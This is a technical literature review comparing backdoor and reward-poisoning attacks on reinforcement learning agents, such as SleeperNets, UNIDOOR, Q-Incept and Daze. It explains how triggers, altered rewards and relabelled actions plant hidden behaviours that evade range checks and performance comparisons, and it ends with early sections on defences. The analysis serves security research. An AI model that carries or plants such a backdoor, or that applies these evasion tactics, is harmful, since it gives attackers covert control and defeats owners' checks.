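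An attack can meet one definition of stealth and fail the other. Suppose two lanes of a road are equally fast, but the clean agent prefers the left lane and the poisoned agent prefers the right. Both earn the same reward, but their policies differ in almost every state. Now suppose the poisoned agent drives exactly like the clean one, except that it brakes too late at one rare junction. The average divergence between the policies is tiny, but a crash there could lose the agent most of its reward.

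Both papers report rewards from whole episodes rather than the quantities they define. These rewards fit the value definition better than the behavioural one. SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on all six tasks. UNIDOOR agents had an average benign task performance (BTP) of 0.939 with one backdoor and 0.956 with several, and the lowest average for any task was 0.819, on Hopper. Ma and colleagues do not list the BTP of unpoisoned agents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the attack caused.

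A real victim would find a small performance loss even harder to notice, because they usually have no agent trained without the attack to compare with. Performance also varies between clean runs. On Safety Car, for example, SleeperNets' average loss was much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Why similar-looking plots are weak evidence

Ma and colleagues also compared clean and backdoored agents by eye. They ran both for 10,000 steps without the trigger and plotted how often each state variable took each value. The distributions were nearly identical. They then plotted the agents' neuron activity using t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep similar points close together. The two sets of points were indistinguishable, and animations of the agents looked alike.

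These comparisons support the claim that the agents behave normally when the backdoor is inactive. They provide much less evidence about whether a detector could find the backdoor, because a detector can try possible triggers or inspect the network's weights. A few connections that matter only when the trigger is present may not affect a plot made without it, even if their weights are unusually large, as *Angel or Demon* found.

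The t-SNE maps are especially weak evidence. t-SNE discards much of the information in the data, so a difference in one or two neurons can disappear from the map. Ma and colleagues also report no statistical test and no comparison between two clean agents, which would show how much difference to expect from chance. The maps cover only the finished agent, but a victim may also inspect the training record, which contains the false rewards.

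### The number of altered steps

SleeperNets' attacker can stop whenever the backdoor is working perfectly, while UNIDOOR's attacker keeps altering steps until training ends.

The table compares the two attacks using settings from the published experiments. The last column gives the chance that a victim who checks 1,000 random steps will come across at least one altered step.

| Attack and setting | Share of steps | Altered steps per million | Chance of finding one in 1,000 |
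|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR, every 16 steps | 6.25% | 62,500 | Over 99.9% |
| UNIDOOR, every 32 steps | 3.13% | 31,250 | Over 99.9% |
| UNIDOOR, every 48 steps | 2.08% | 20,833 | Over 99.9% |
| UNIDOOR, every 64 steps | 1.56% | 15,625 | Over 99.9% |
| SleeperNets, Highway Merge budget | 0.5% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| SleeperNets, Breakout budget | 0.03% | 300 | 26% |
| SleeperNets, Breakout after stopping early | 0.001% | 10 | 1% |
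| SleeperNets, Bitcoin after stopping early | 0.0006% | 6 | 0.6% |

UNIDOOR's lowest tested poisoning rate is about 1,560 times SleeperNets' rate on Breakout, but only about three times SleeperNets' budget for Highway Merge. The comparison is rough because the two papers have no task in common, and because Ma and colleagues did not look for the lowest rate at which UNIDOOR works. Their results on the Gym tasks hardly changed between poisoning intervals of 16 and 64 steps, so a longer interval, and so a lower rate, might have worked as well.

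The papers also count altered data differently. SleeperNets' rate covers only the steps where the attacker adds the trigger, but the attacker also changes the reward of the step before each one, so the true share of altered transitions can be up to twice the reported rate. UNIDOOR's shares apply only after the initial freeze, so its average over the whole run is slightly lower than the shares in the table.

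A fixed interval also lets a victim who finds a few altered steps, spaced at multiples of 64 steps, work out where the others are. UNIDOOR's attacker can avoid this by choosing steps at random instead, which Ma and colleagues allow.

Altering few steps also helps protect normal performance. When Rathbun and colleagues raised SleeperNets' budget from 0.5% to 5% on Highway Merge, the average benign return fell from 99.1% of normal to 77.4%. The runs at 5% varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points.

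### The size of the false rewards

Rathbun and colleagues call the size of the altered rewards the main limitation of SleeperNets. The future value that the attack subtracts has no fixed limit. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99. The next state then has a value of 100, and the theoretical backdoor reward for ignoring the trigger is 0 − 0.99 × 100 = −99. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is −999.

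In their follow-up paper on adversarial inception, Rathbun and colleagues show that this happens in practice. Rewards in their version of Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A victim can catch such rewards by flagging any that fall outside the task's range. This check never flags an honest reward if the victim knows the true limits. It works less well on a task whose rewards range from −100 to 100, for example, because a false reward of 6 would be within the limits.

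UNIDOOR can fail the same check even before its search raises the reward. In CartPole, every step gives a reward of 1, so the first penalty of −1 is outside the normal range.

### Q-Incept: an attack with bounded rewards

The follow-up paper adds a rule that altered rewards must stay within the task's own reward range. In the experiments, the attacker uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far as the limits. Under this rule, the backdoor reward often cannot be large enough to make up for the later rewards the agent loses by taking the target action.

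Rathbun and colleagues therefore change which outcomes seem to follow the target action. They call this *adversarial inception* and their attack Q-Incept. After an episode ends, the attacker uses a Q-network trained on the victim's experience to estimate how good each recorded action was. The attacker then favours steps where the action was unusually good or bad.

At a good step, the attacker adds the trigger and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In Highway Merge, the record might show that the car moved right and then merged safely, when it had actually moved left. At a bad step, the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the action alone, so that ignoring the trigger seems to lead to a bad outcome. The attacker sets the reward to the highest allowed value if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest allowed value otherwise.

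UNIDOOR can also make the target action look safe by overwriting actions in the stored record, but it does not select steps by how well they turned out.

The relabelling solves the problem that reward clipping caused on Rathbun and colleagues' small task, where the target action could earn at most 1 and the other action was worth 9. With inception, the target action also gets credit for the later rewards in the record, so it appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, which is more than the other action's 9.

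Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is then always the best choice in a triggered state, and that a policy is optimal in the normal states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. Their proof leaves out the reward limits for simplicity, but the first result is weaker when those limits apply. In the theoretical version, the attacker can give the target action only as much extra reward as it can take back from the preceding step, so it can add nothing if the preceding reward is already at the minimum. In a task where most rewards are 0 and none are negative, the target action may therefore only tie with the best alternative.

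The practical attack always writes the highest or lowest allowed reward, which Rathbun and colleagues found more effective. But those limits can then prevent it from fully correcting the preceding reward, so the theorem about normal behaviour does not strictly cover the attack as they ran it.

### What the bound does to SleeperNets and TrojDRL

Rathbun and colleagues tested all three attacks under the reward limits on seven tasks, including CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a computer network. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five runs, at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried for each task.

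| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

The limits made little difference on Breakout, where a single wrong move rarely matters. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets had succeeded 100% of the time without limits while altering at most 0.5% of the steps. With the limits, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, even with a budget 20 times as large. Poisoning more steps did not reliably help the older attacks. On Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time when it poisoned 0.1% of the steps, but never when it poisoned 0.3%.

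The settings may have put SleeperNets at a disadvantage. Rathbun and colleagues set α to 1, so the attack subtracted the whole estimated future value before applying the reward limits. If the discount factor is 0.9, the next state is worth 4 and rewards must lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets computes a reward of −2.6 for the target action and −4.6 for any other action. The limits turn both into 0, which removes the difference that was supposed to teach the agent the backdoor. A smaller α might have preserved some of that difference. But TrojDRL does not have this problem and also failed on most of the tasks, so the limits clearly matter too.

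Relabelling accounts for most of Q-Incept's success. On CAGE-2, a version without it never had a success rate above 5%. Q-Incept also needs little poisoning on some tasks. On Q\*bert, its success rate reached 98.3% with a poisoning rate of 0.03%, which SleeperNets also used for that game, but dropped to 21.1% at 0.01%.

Q-Incept is less stealthy in other ways. It changed the recorded action in about half of the steps it poisoned, and in about 87% of them by the end of training on CAGE-2. A victim who keeps a separate log of the agent's actual actions could find the mismatches by comparing it with the training record. Q-Incept also slows training because it has to train an extra Q-network. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, 30% slower than the 1,038 under SleeperNets, though Rathbun and colleagues expect that running the two training processes in parallel would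 narrow the gap.

The Q-Incept paper describes normal performance under its attack as better than or comparable to that under the other attacks. This is true of most tasks, but on Pacman the average score was 583 with Q-Incept and 666 with SleeperNets. At the lower poisoning rate, the scores were 457 and 585, respectively.

Highway Merge remained difficult partly because the agent learned faster than the attacker's Q-network. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained Q-network in advance, the success rate rose to 93.4%. That would require access to the victim's task before the attack, the same requirement they criticised in BadRL.

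### Does UNIDOOR need less access?

Ma and colleagues say their attack makes less restrictive assumptions than earlier attacks, including SleeperNets. Their attacker does not have to control the training or know the victim's algorithm, network or schedule. However, an attacker who knows little about a system may still need extensive access to it.

UNIDOOR's attacker must rewrite transitions, including the actions. To test the backdoor live, as the appendix describes, the attacker must also interfere with the environment or the agent's observations. UNIDOOR's attacker therefore needs about as much access as the attacker in the strong version of TrojDRL.

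The claim holds against BadRL, which needs a simulator of the task, but not against the weak version of TrojDRL or the basic version of SleeperNets, neither of which changes the agent's actions. However, SleeperNets' very low poisoning rates on Breakout and Bitcoin trading also depend on testing the backdoor during training.

Ma and colleagues describe four possible attackers: a company that sells agents, a dishonest employee, an outside firm that trains agents for clients, and someone who alters a shared agent and uploads it again. These attackers are plausible mainly because their positions already give them access. Ma and colleagues also assume, oddly, that the outside firm does not know the learning algorithm or the training schedule, even though the client hired it to do the training.

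### Backdoors that need less access

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) argue that the access SleeperNets, Q-Incept, TrojDRL and BadRL require is impractical outside academic research. They say an attacker would have to break into a secure training system, understand private code and avoid detection while changing data in memory. They present two alternatives and test them on six Atari games.

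TrojanentRL hides the backdoor in a software component that the victim downloads and uses to store experience during training. Retraining the agent does not remove the backdoor if the victim keeps using that component. The attacker needs less intrusive access to plant the malicious code, but the code then alters training data from inside the victim's machine, with much the same power as a more intrusive attack. InfrectroRL changes the weights of a trained agent. It needs no training data and takes minutes of computing time, whereas training-time attacks can take hours or days.

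Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, go further and argue that the access assumed in earlier work "would obviate the need to attack". Their attacker supplies a ready-made agent for the victim to train against. This agent makes only legal moves, but it sometimes plays a particular sequence as the trigger. If the victim responds as the attacker wants, the agent starts losing on purpose, so the victim's own reward function reinforces the response. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the victim's returns by 80%.

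That 3% is higher than any rate in the SleeperNets paper's main experiments, but the rates are not directly comparable. Nothing in the record is false here, so a range check or a log of actions would show no discrepancy. However, the attack requires a task with other agents and a victim willing to train with one from an untrusted source.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* considers a malicious developer who releases a rigged simulator. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code calculates the rewards. The developer cannot see or change those rewards, and so cannot use SleeperNets or UNIDOOR. If the agent ignores the trigger, the paper's attack, Daze, replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. The agent earns less then, so it learns to take the target action instead.

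Daze matched or outperformed older attacks in simulation and also worked on a real robot. The trigger made the robot accelerate at an intersection and crash into another robot. The reported poisoning rate again understates the interference, because it counts the steps with a trigger but not the random steps that may follow.

| Attack | Where the attacker gets in | Reads the victim's rewards | Changes the rewards |
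|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Stored episodes | Yes | Yes |
| UNIDOOR | Transitions and live observations | Yes | Yes |
| Q-Incept | Stored episodes | Yes | Yes |
| TrojanentRL | Downloaded software component | Yes | Yes |
| InfrectroRL | Finished agent | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | Another agent in the task | No | No |
| Daze | Simulator | No | No |

The objection by Liu and colleagues applies most strongly to an outside intruder, who could often do more direct damage after breaking into a training machine. It applies less to a contractor who trains agents for clients. The contractor already has all the access that SleeperNets needs, but loses it once the client takes over the agent. A backdoor would let the agent pass the client's tests and still give the contractor a way to control it afterwards.

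## How have the two attacks fared against TrojDRL, BadRL and each other?

SleeperNets and UNIDOOR each outperformed TrojDRL and BadRL in the paper that introduced it, but both papers tested reduced versions of the older attacks. A later paper, *Angel or Demon*, compares all four, and there UNIDOOR had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than SleeperNets on every group of tasks. SleeperNets averaged between about 50% and 70% in that comparison when the attacker planted the backdoor during training, although it had reached 100% on all six tasks in its own paper. However, the comparison ran SleeperNets with one fixed setting on every task, and five of the seven researchers had also worked on UNIDOOR.

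### SleeperNets on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets, TrojDRL and BadRL on two Atari games, Breakout and Q\*bert, and on Car Racing, Highway Merge, Safety Car and Bitcoin trading. They trained all the agents with PPO. On each task, the three attacks used the same handmade trigger, target action and poisoning budget. The researchers included the Atari games to check the results of earlier papers. Both games were easy to attack, so they concentrated on the other four tasks.

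The table shows averages over three runs. BRR is the benign return ratio, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets ASR | TrojDRL ASR | BadRL ASR | SleeperNets BRR | TrojDRL BRR | BadRL BRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
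| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |

On three of the six tasks, TrojDRL came within three percentage points of SleeperNets, so the evidence that SleeperNets is better comes mainly from the other three: Highway Merge, Safety Car and Car Racing.

In Car Racing, results varied widely between runs. TrojDRL's three runs averaged 73.0% with a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which is possible only if two of them reached about 100% and the third about 19%. So TrojDRL usually planted the backdoor, but its agents drove so badly that a victim would have noticed. BadRL's agents drove normally, but the spread in its results implies that the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in only one run.

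Rathbun and colleagues write that SleeperNets preserved more return than TrojDRL on all six tasks. The capped figures support this on only four of them, because both attacks score 100% on Q\*bert and Bitcoin trading.

They also measured return during training, when the trigger in an inner-loop attack such as TrojDRL can cause crashes. Part of TrojDRL's lower return may therefore come from the attack in progress rather than from worse driving on roads without the trigger. SleeperNets avoids this loss of return. A victim watching the training would see the lower return whatever its cause.

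The table gives each attack's result at the best setting tried. TrojDRL and BadRL had two settings per task, a low and a high value of the reward constant c. SleeperNets usually had six, because Rathbun and colleagues also varied α, the share of the estimated future return that the attacker subtracts. The extra settings gave SleeperNets a better chance of a good result. But the researchers chose the values of c to suit the older attacks, and SleeperNets used the same values everywhere except on Highway Merge.

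SleeperNets had a clear lead over TrojDRL on Highway Merge, Safety Car and Car Racing, but only the reported Car Racing result depended on removing future rewards. The reported results on the other two tasks come from α = 0, where the false reward is a fixed ±c, as in TrojDRL. SleeperNets differed there in that the attacker edited the record after the episode and corrected the preceding reward, so these two results are better evidence for outer-loop poisoning than for the reward formula.

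### The poisoning budget on Highway Merge

Rathbun and colleagues repeated the Highway Merge test with six poisoning budgets, keeping c at 40 and α at 0.

| Budget | SleeperNets ASR | TrojDRL ASR | BadRL ASR | SleeperNets BRR | TrojDRL BRR | BadRL BRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 88.7% | 100% |
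| 1% | 100% | 73.0% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 82.4% | 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 92.1% | 10.9% | 98.0% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 37.4% | 77.4% | 64.8% | 93.7% |

The TrojDRL and BadRL rows appear to be swapped in the original appendix table. Its BadRL row shows 57.2% at a budget of 0.5%, which is TrojDRL's result in the main comparison, where BadRL scored 0.2%. The main text also describes TrojDRL as the only older attack to exceed 90%. The table above labels the rows to match the main text.

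SleeperNets did about as well with a poisoning budget of 0.25% as TrojDRL did with 2.5%. TrojDRL also reduced the agent's return more, by 11% at the 2.5% budget. At 0.1%, all three attacks failed. SleeperNets therefore has a large advantage within a certain range of budgets, but this experiment covers only one task, with three runs per budget.

BadRL, which finds few states worth poisoning on this road, improved only when the budget was very generous.

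The appendix contains other slips. According to the main text, BadRL exceeded 1% only at a budget of 5%, but the figures include 10.9% at 2.5%. For TrojDRL with c = 30 and a budget of 0.5%, one table gives a success rate of 17.3% and another gives 30.6%. The first has a standard deviation of 51.5 points, which is impossible for three percentages with that average. These errors don't cast doubt on the ranking on Highway Merge, where the gaps are much larger than the discrepancies, but they make small differences between the figures unreliable.

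### UNIDOOR on eleven tasks

Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on six Gym tasks, two multi-agent games and three robot tasks, with 53 backdoor designs in all. Agents learned the Gym and robot tasks with PPO. They learned each game once with DDPG, which trains each agent separately, and once with MADDPG, which trains the agents together. Both algorithms suit continuous actions. Counting each game once per algorithm gives 13 scenarios.

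The comparison covered four other ways of setting the backdoor reward. TrojDRL uses ±1, BadRL uses the smallest positive reward, TW gives a bonus of 10, and IDT makes a negative reward positive when the agent takes the target action and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. TW comes from a watermarking scheme, which plants a hidden behaviour in an agent so its owner can later prove ownership.

The table gives comprehensive performance (CP), the combined score for ASR and benign task performance (BTP), averaged over the scenarios:

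| Reward rule | One backdoor | Several backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | 0.861 | 0.730 |
| TW | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| TrojDRL | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| IDT | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| BadRL | 0.349 | 0.334 |

UNIDOOR had the highest CP in 11 of the 13 scenarios with one backdoor and in 8 of the 13 with several. Its results also varied less between scenarios. With one backdoor, the standard deviation of its CP was 0.101, compared with 0.338 for TrojDRL and 0.343 for BadRL. This is good evidence that the search carries over from task to task.

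The size of the lead depends heavily on the multi-agent games, as the averages for each group show:

| Tasks | Backdoors | UNIDOOR | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | One | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gym | Several | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Multi-agent games | One | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Multi-agent games | Several | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Robots | One | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Robots | Several | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

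Without the games, UNIDOOR's lead over TrojDRL would fall from 0.31 to 0.14 with one backdoor, and from 0.17 to 0.08 with several. On the robot tasks with several backdoors, a fixed reward of ±1 did practically as well as the search.

TrojDRL's rule hardly worked in the games. A reward of ±1 was probably too small, since TW's larger bonus reached a CP of 0.35 with one backdoor. BadRL's rule also failed on the robot tasks, where its average ASR was 0.04 with one backdoor. When rewards can take any value, the smallest positive one may be close to zero, which gives the agent almost no reason to learn the backdoor.

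When the agent had several backdoors, TW also beat UNIDOOR on four of the six Gym tasks (CartPole, Lunar Lander, MountainCar and Pendulum), but by at most 0.03. On Bipedal Walker, TW's CP was 0.509, while UNIDOOR's was 0.847. The search improves UNIDOOR's average mainly by avoiding such failures, and a well-chosen fixed bonus can match or slightly beat it on a particular task.

### What the older attacks lost

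Both papers removed parts of TrojDRL and BadRL before testing them:

| Part of the original attack | Rathbun and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL's fixed reward | Kept | Kept |
| TrojDRL's action tampering | Removed | Not stated |
| BadRL's fixed reward | Kept, with c chosen for each task | Kept |
| BadRL's selection of harmful states | Kept | Removed |
| BadRL's optimised trigger | Removed | Removed |

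Rathbun and colleagues used BadRL-M and the weak version of TrojDRL because they wanted attackers with similar access and the same trigger, so that any difference would come from the poisoning method. This is a sensible way to compare reward methods, but it doesn't show how the strong version of TrojDRL would have done on Highway Merge. That version tampers with the agent's actions, which would supply the moves to the right that a trained agent seldom makes.

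Ma and colleagues went further and kept only the reward rules. Their version of BadRL does not pick the states where the target action would do the most harm, although this selection is the main idea of the original attack. In CartPole, the smallest positive reward is 1, so BadRL and TrojDRL have the same reward rule, and their scores are identical.

It's unclear whether these rules ran with UNIDOOR's action tampering. The robot results suggest they did, since TrojDRL's rule averaged an ASR of 0.974 on those tasks, while UNIDOOR's fell to 0.421 without tampering. If they did, TrojDRL's rule had most of what the strong version of the original TrojDRL attack provides, and the comparison was more favorable to TrojDRL than to BadRL.

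*Angel or Demon* provides a rough check on how much BadRL loses without its optimised trigger, because the researchers attacked trained agents with and without trigger optimisation. With optimisation, the average ASR fell from 0.698 to 0.667 on CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum. On Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, the ASR rose from 0.277 to 0.326, with a standard deviation of 0.462. The optimised trigger therefore made no reliable difference on these tasks. However, Cui and colleagues developed it for Atari images and used far smaller poisoning budgets.

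Neither paper's results rank the complete attacks or compare SleeperNets with UNIDOOR. Rathbun and colleagues published SleeperNets before UNIDOOR existed. Ma and colleagues cite SleeperNets and call it task-specific and dependent on expert knowledge, but they did not test it.

### A direct comparison

*Angel or Demon*, presented at ICML in 2026, mainly examines how techniques that help a network keep learning affect backdoors. It also includes runs of TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR on the same tasks without those techniques, so the four attacks can be compared.

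The researchers used nine of UNIDOOR's eleven tasks, leaving out the two multi-agent games, and trained all agents with PPO. They designed 47 backdoors in the style of the UNIDOOR tests, 27 with one trigger and 20 with several. For each attack, they ran every design three times with the backdoor planted during training and three times with it added to a trained agent, making 141 runs of each kind.

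They also changed the attacks, adding action tampering to all of them and removing BadRL's trigger optimisation. They capped the poisoning rate at 0.4% and ran SleeperNets with c = 5 and α = 0.5 on every task.

The table gives ASR followed by BTP for backdoors planted during training. The classic control tasks are CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum, and the robots are Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah.

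| Attack | Classic control | Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | 0.801 / 0.996 | 0.834 / 0.908 | 0.888 / 0.897 |
| SleeperNets | 0.705 / 0.935 | 0.620 / 0.991 | 0.493 / 0.860 |
| TrojDRL | 0.673 / 0.997 | 0.543 / 0.972 | 0.974 / 0.720 |
| BadRL | 0.613 / 0.956 | 0.435 / 0.988 | 0.025 / 0.992 |

A second appendix table repeats these results but gives SleeperNets an ASR of 0.460 on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. Because the results are the same ones, the table's SleeperNets figures of 0.705, 0.460 and 0.493 also describe backdoors planted during training. We can't tell from the printed averages which number is correct, because each table's average fits its own figure. The higher one is more likely, judging by a neighbouring set of runs in which the researchers added very mild weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. In those runs, TrojDRL's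 and BadRL's results on these two tasks stayed the same to three decimal places, and SleeperNets' ASR was 0.620.

Whichever figure is right, UNIDOOR did better than SleeperNets in all three groups. SleeperNets had a higher ASR than BadRL in all three, but a much lower one than TrojDRL on the robots. TrojDRL's ASR there was even higher than UNIDOOR's, but its BTP was only 0.720, while unpoisoned agents averaged 0.989 over the nine tasks.

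On the classic tasks, some of each attack's success would have occurred without poisoning. CartPole, for example, has only two actions, so an agent that ignored the trigger would still sometimes take the target action. The differences between the attacks' success rates on these tasks are therefore more informative than the rates themselves, but they are modest given standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.19.

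All the attacks struggled more with agents that had already finished training, except on the classic tasks:

| Attack | Classic control | Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | 0.772 / 1.000 | 0.326 / 1.000 | 0.264 / 0.716 |
| SleeperNets | 0.724 / 1.000 | 0.149 / 1.000 | 0.099 / 0.707 |
| TrojDRL | 0.749 / 1.000 | 0.184 / 1.000 | 0.344 / 0.722 |
| BadRL | 0.698 / 1.000 | 0.277 / 1.000 | 0.005 / 0.833 |

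One of the original tables lists 0.109 instead of 0.149 for SleeperNets on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, but the average printed beneath it is consistent only with 0.149.

UNIDOOR again had a higher ASR than SleeperNets in every group, though neither attack was dependable outside classic control. TrojDRL's apparent lead on the robots is doubtful. Its separate results for Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah average 0.273, not 0.344, which would put it level with UNIDOOR. Nearly all of TrojDRL's success on these robots came from Hopper, where the attack taught the robot to obey the trigger (ASR 0.785) but ruined its ability to hop (BTP 0.023).

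### Shared researchers and matching results

*Angel or Demon* shares five authors with the UNIDOOR paper and takes its tasks and most of its backdoor designs from the UNIDOOR tests. Rathbun and colleagues also had their own attack to promote when they tested TrojDRL and BadRL. These ties do not make the results wrong, but researchers know their own attack best and may set it up better than someone else's. However, *Angel or Demon* was not designed to promote UNIDOOR, and its tables include a result in which TrojDRL had a higher success rate than UNIDOOR.

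The robot results for backdoors planted during training may not be new either. In the table, UNIDOOR has an ASR of 0.888 and a BTP of 0.897, TrojDRL has 0.974 and 0.720, and BadRL has 0.025 and 0.992. Averaging the single-backdoor and multiple-backdoor results that Ma and colleagues published in 2025 gives the same six numbers to three decimal places. The simplest explanation is that the later paper reuses the earlier runs, in which case only SleeperNets' robot result is new.

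That matters because the reused runs may have had more poisoning than SleeperNets was allowed, which would make the robot comparison unfair to SleeperNets. In their Gym tests, Ma and colleagues altered at least 1.6% of the steps after the initial freeze, about four times the later limit of 0.4%, but they don't give a separate rate for the robots. The Gym results don't match the earlier paper in this way, so UNIDOOR's lead on those tasks is firmer evidence.

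### Why SleeperNets fell from 100%

The two sets of tests share no tasks and differ in action types, reward settings, triggers and poisoning rates. Several of these differences could have lowered SleeperNets' success.

Rathbun and colleagues did not originally test SleeperNets on **continuous actions**. For Car Racing, Safety Car and Bitcoin trading, they replaced the continuous range of actions with a list of discrete choices. Their research group later extended SleeperNets and TrojDRL to continuous actions for *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. On Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, with 1% of the steps poisoned, both attacks struggled. Daze, an attack that cannot see or change rewards, did better on both ASR and benign return. The group suggests that reward poisoning may need new extensions to work reliably with continuous actions. This is strong evidence of a real problem because the researchers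 were reporting a weakness in their own earlier attack.

Even so, continuous actions cannot explain the whole fall. Only one of the four classic tasks, Pendulum, has them. If the four tasks count equally towards SleeperNets' average ASR of 0.705, its average on the other three was at most 0.94, even if it never succeeded on Pendulum. If it did as well on Pendulum as TrojDRL's rule did in UNIDOOR's single-backdoor tests, its average on the other three would be 0.72.

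A shortage of target actions doesn't explain the robot results either. *Angel or Demon* adds action tampering to SleeperNets to solve that problem, and TrojDRL's simpler reward worked 97% of the time on the same robots.

**Tuning** is a more convincing explanation for the discrete tasks. Rathbun and colleagues reported the best combination of α and c for each task. Averaging all their results for each value of α, over six tasks and two values of c, gives a less flattering picture:

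| α | Average ASR in SleeperNets' own tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 94% |

The later study fixed α at 0.5. In its own tests, SleeperNets averaged about 92% at that value instead of 100%, even with the better of the two values of c for each task. The whole shortfall came from Car Racing and Highway Merge. Setting α to 0.5 also loses the main theoretical advantage of α = 1, which is that any positive c is enough. At α = 0.5 and c = 5, the backdoor reward can outweigh a discounted later loss of at most 20.

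The nine tasks have rewards on different scales, so a single value of c suits them poorly. In CartPole, each step earns 1, so a backdoor reward of 5 is large. In Lunar Lander, a crash costs 100 points, so an agent would still avoid a target action that led to a crash unless action tampering hid the loss. Rathbun and colleagues used values of c from 0.05 to 40 in their own tests. UNIDOOR searches for a suitable reward on each task, which gave it an advantage over SleeperNets with its fixed settings.

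Testing SleeperNets at one fixed setting is reasonable if the comparison is meant to represent an attacker who gets only one attempt at a victim's training run, since that attacker cannot try six settings and keep the best. It is much weaker evidence of what SleeperNets can do after careful tuning. UNIDOOR also has settings, and Ma and colleagues had already worked out values for them on these same tasks.

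Reward scale alone does not explain the robot results. The robot tasks normalise their rewards, which keeps them within a modest range. If c = 5 had been too large, the agents should have learned the backdoor and lost their normal skills. Instead, SleeperNets had a much lower ASR and a higher BTP than TrojDRL, which used rewards of ±1. SleeperNets' estimates of future reward, each based on a single episode, may have varied so much that they obscured the difference between the target action and the rest. Or SleeperNets may have been run with less poisoning than the attacks it was compared with.

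The poisoning budget of 0.4% was not especially small. Rathbun and colleagues allowed 0.5% on three of their tasks and 0.03% or less on the others. But some tasks have a sharp threshold, which lay between 0.1% and 0.25% on Highway Merge and could be above 0.4% on a harder task.

Short episodes may also have hurt SleeperNets' results. Its published algorithm rounds down the number of steps to poison, so with a budget of 0.4% it poisons nothing in a record shorter than 250 steps. In UNIDOOR's tests, a trained agent finished Acrobot in about 114 steps. A version of SleeperNets that handled such episodes one at a time would never poison them, and *Angel or Demon* does not describe how its version handled them.

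**The triggers** in the later study were also less favourable to SleeperNets. Of the 47 designs, 20 had several triggers, and at least one trigger, the leg-contact reading of 0 in Lunar Lander, also occurs in normal operation. SleeperNets' theory covers neither case. This can help explain why SleeperNets fell short of 100%, but it is a weaker explanation for why UNIDOOR did better, because the other attacks used the same triggers.

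*Angel or Demon* does not vary α or c, so its results cannot show how much each difference contributed. On the Gym tasks, the fixed settings and the harder triggers are probably the main causes, because both would matter even when actions are discrete. The robot results are harder to interpret because the two attacks may have had different amounts of poisoning. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* confirms that SleeperNets has trouble with these robots, but how far it trails UNIDOOR on them is uncertain.

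## Which defences have been tried against them?

Few published studies have tested defences against SleeperNets or UNIDOOR. Further training without poisoning weakened UNIDOOR's backdoors but did not remove them. Later papers report that filtering the agent's observations and planning around the trigger both worked well against SleeperNets, but the filter failed when the trigger resembled normal data. None of the purpose-built defences discussed here has published results against both attacks.

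Rathbun and colleagues tested no defence in the SleeperNets paper. They suggest isolating the systems that train agents and scanning the training record for unusual rewards. Their later tests of another attack, Q-Incept, give some support to scanning, because limits on rewards nearly stopped SleeperNets on several tasks, though not on Breakout. Q-Incept itself works within such limits.

### Training the backdoor away

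An owner who suspects a backdoor can *fine-tune* the agent, training it further on its real task with untampered rewards and no triggers, in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. This requires access to the network's weights and a clean training environment, but no knowledge of the trigger.

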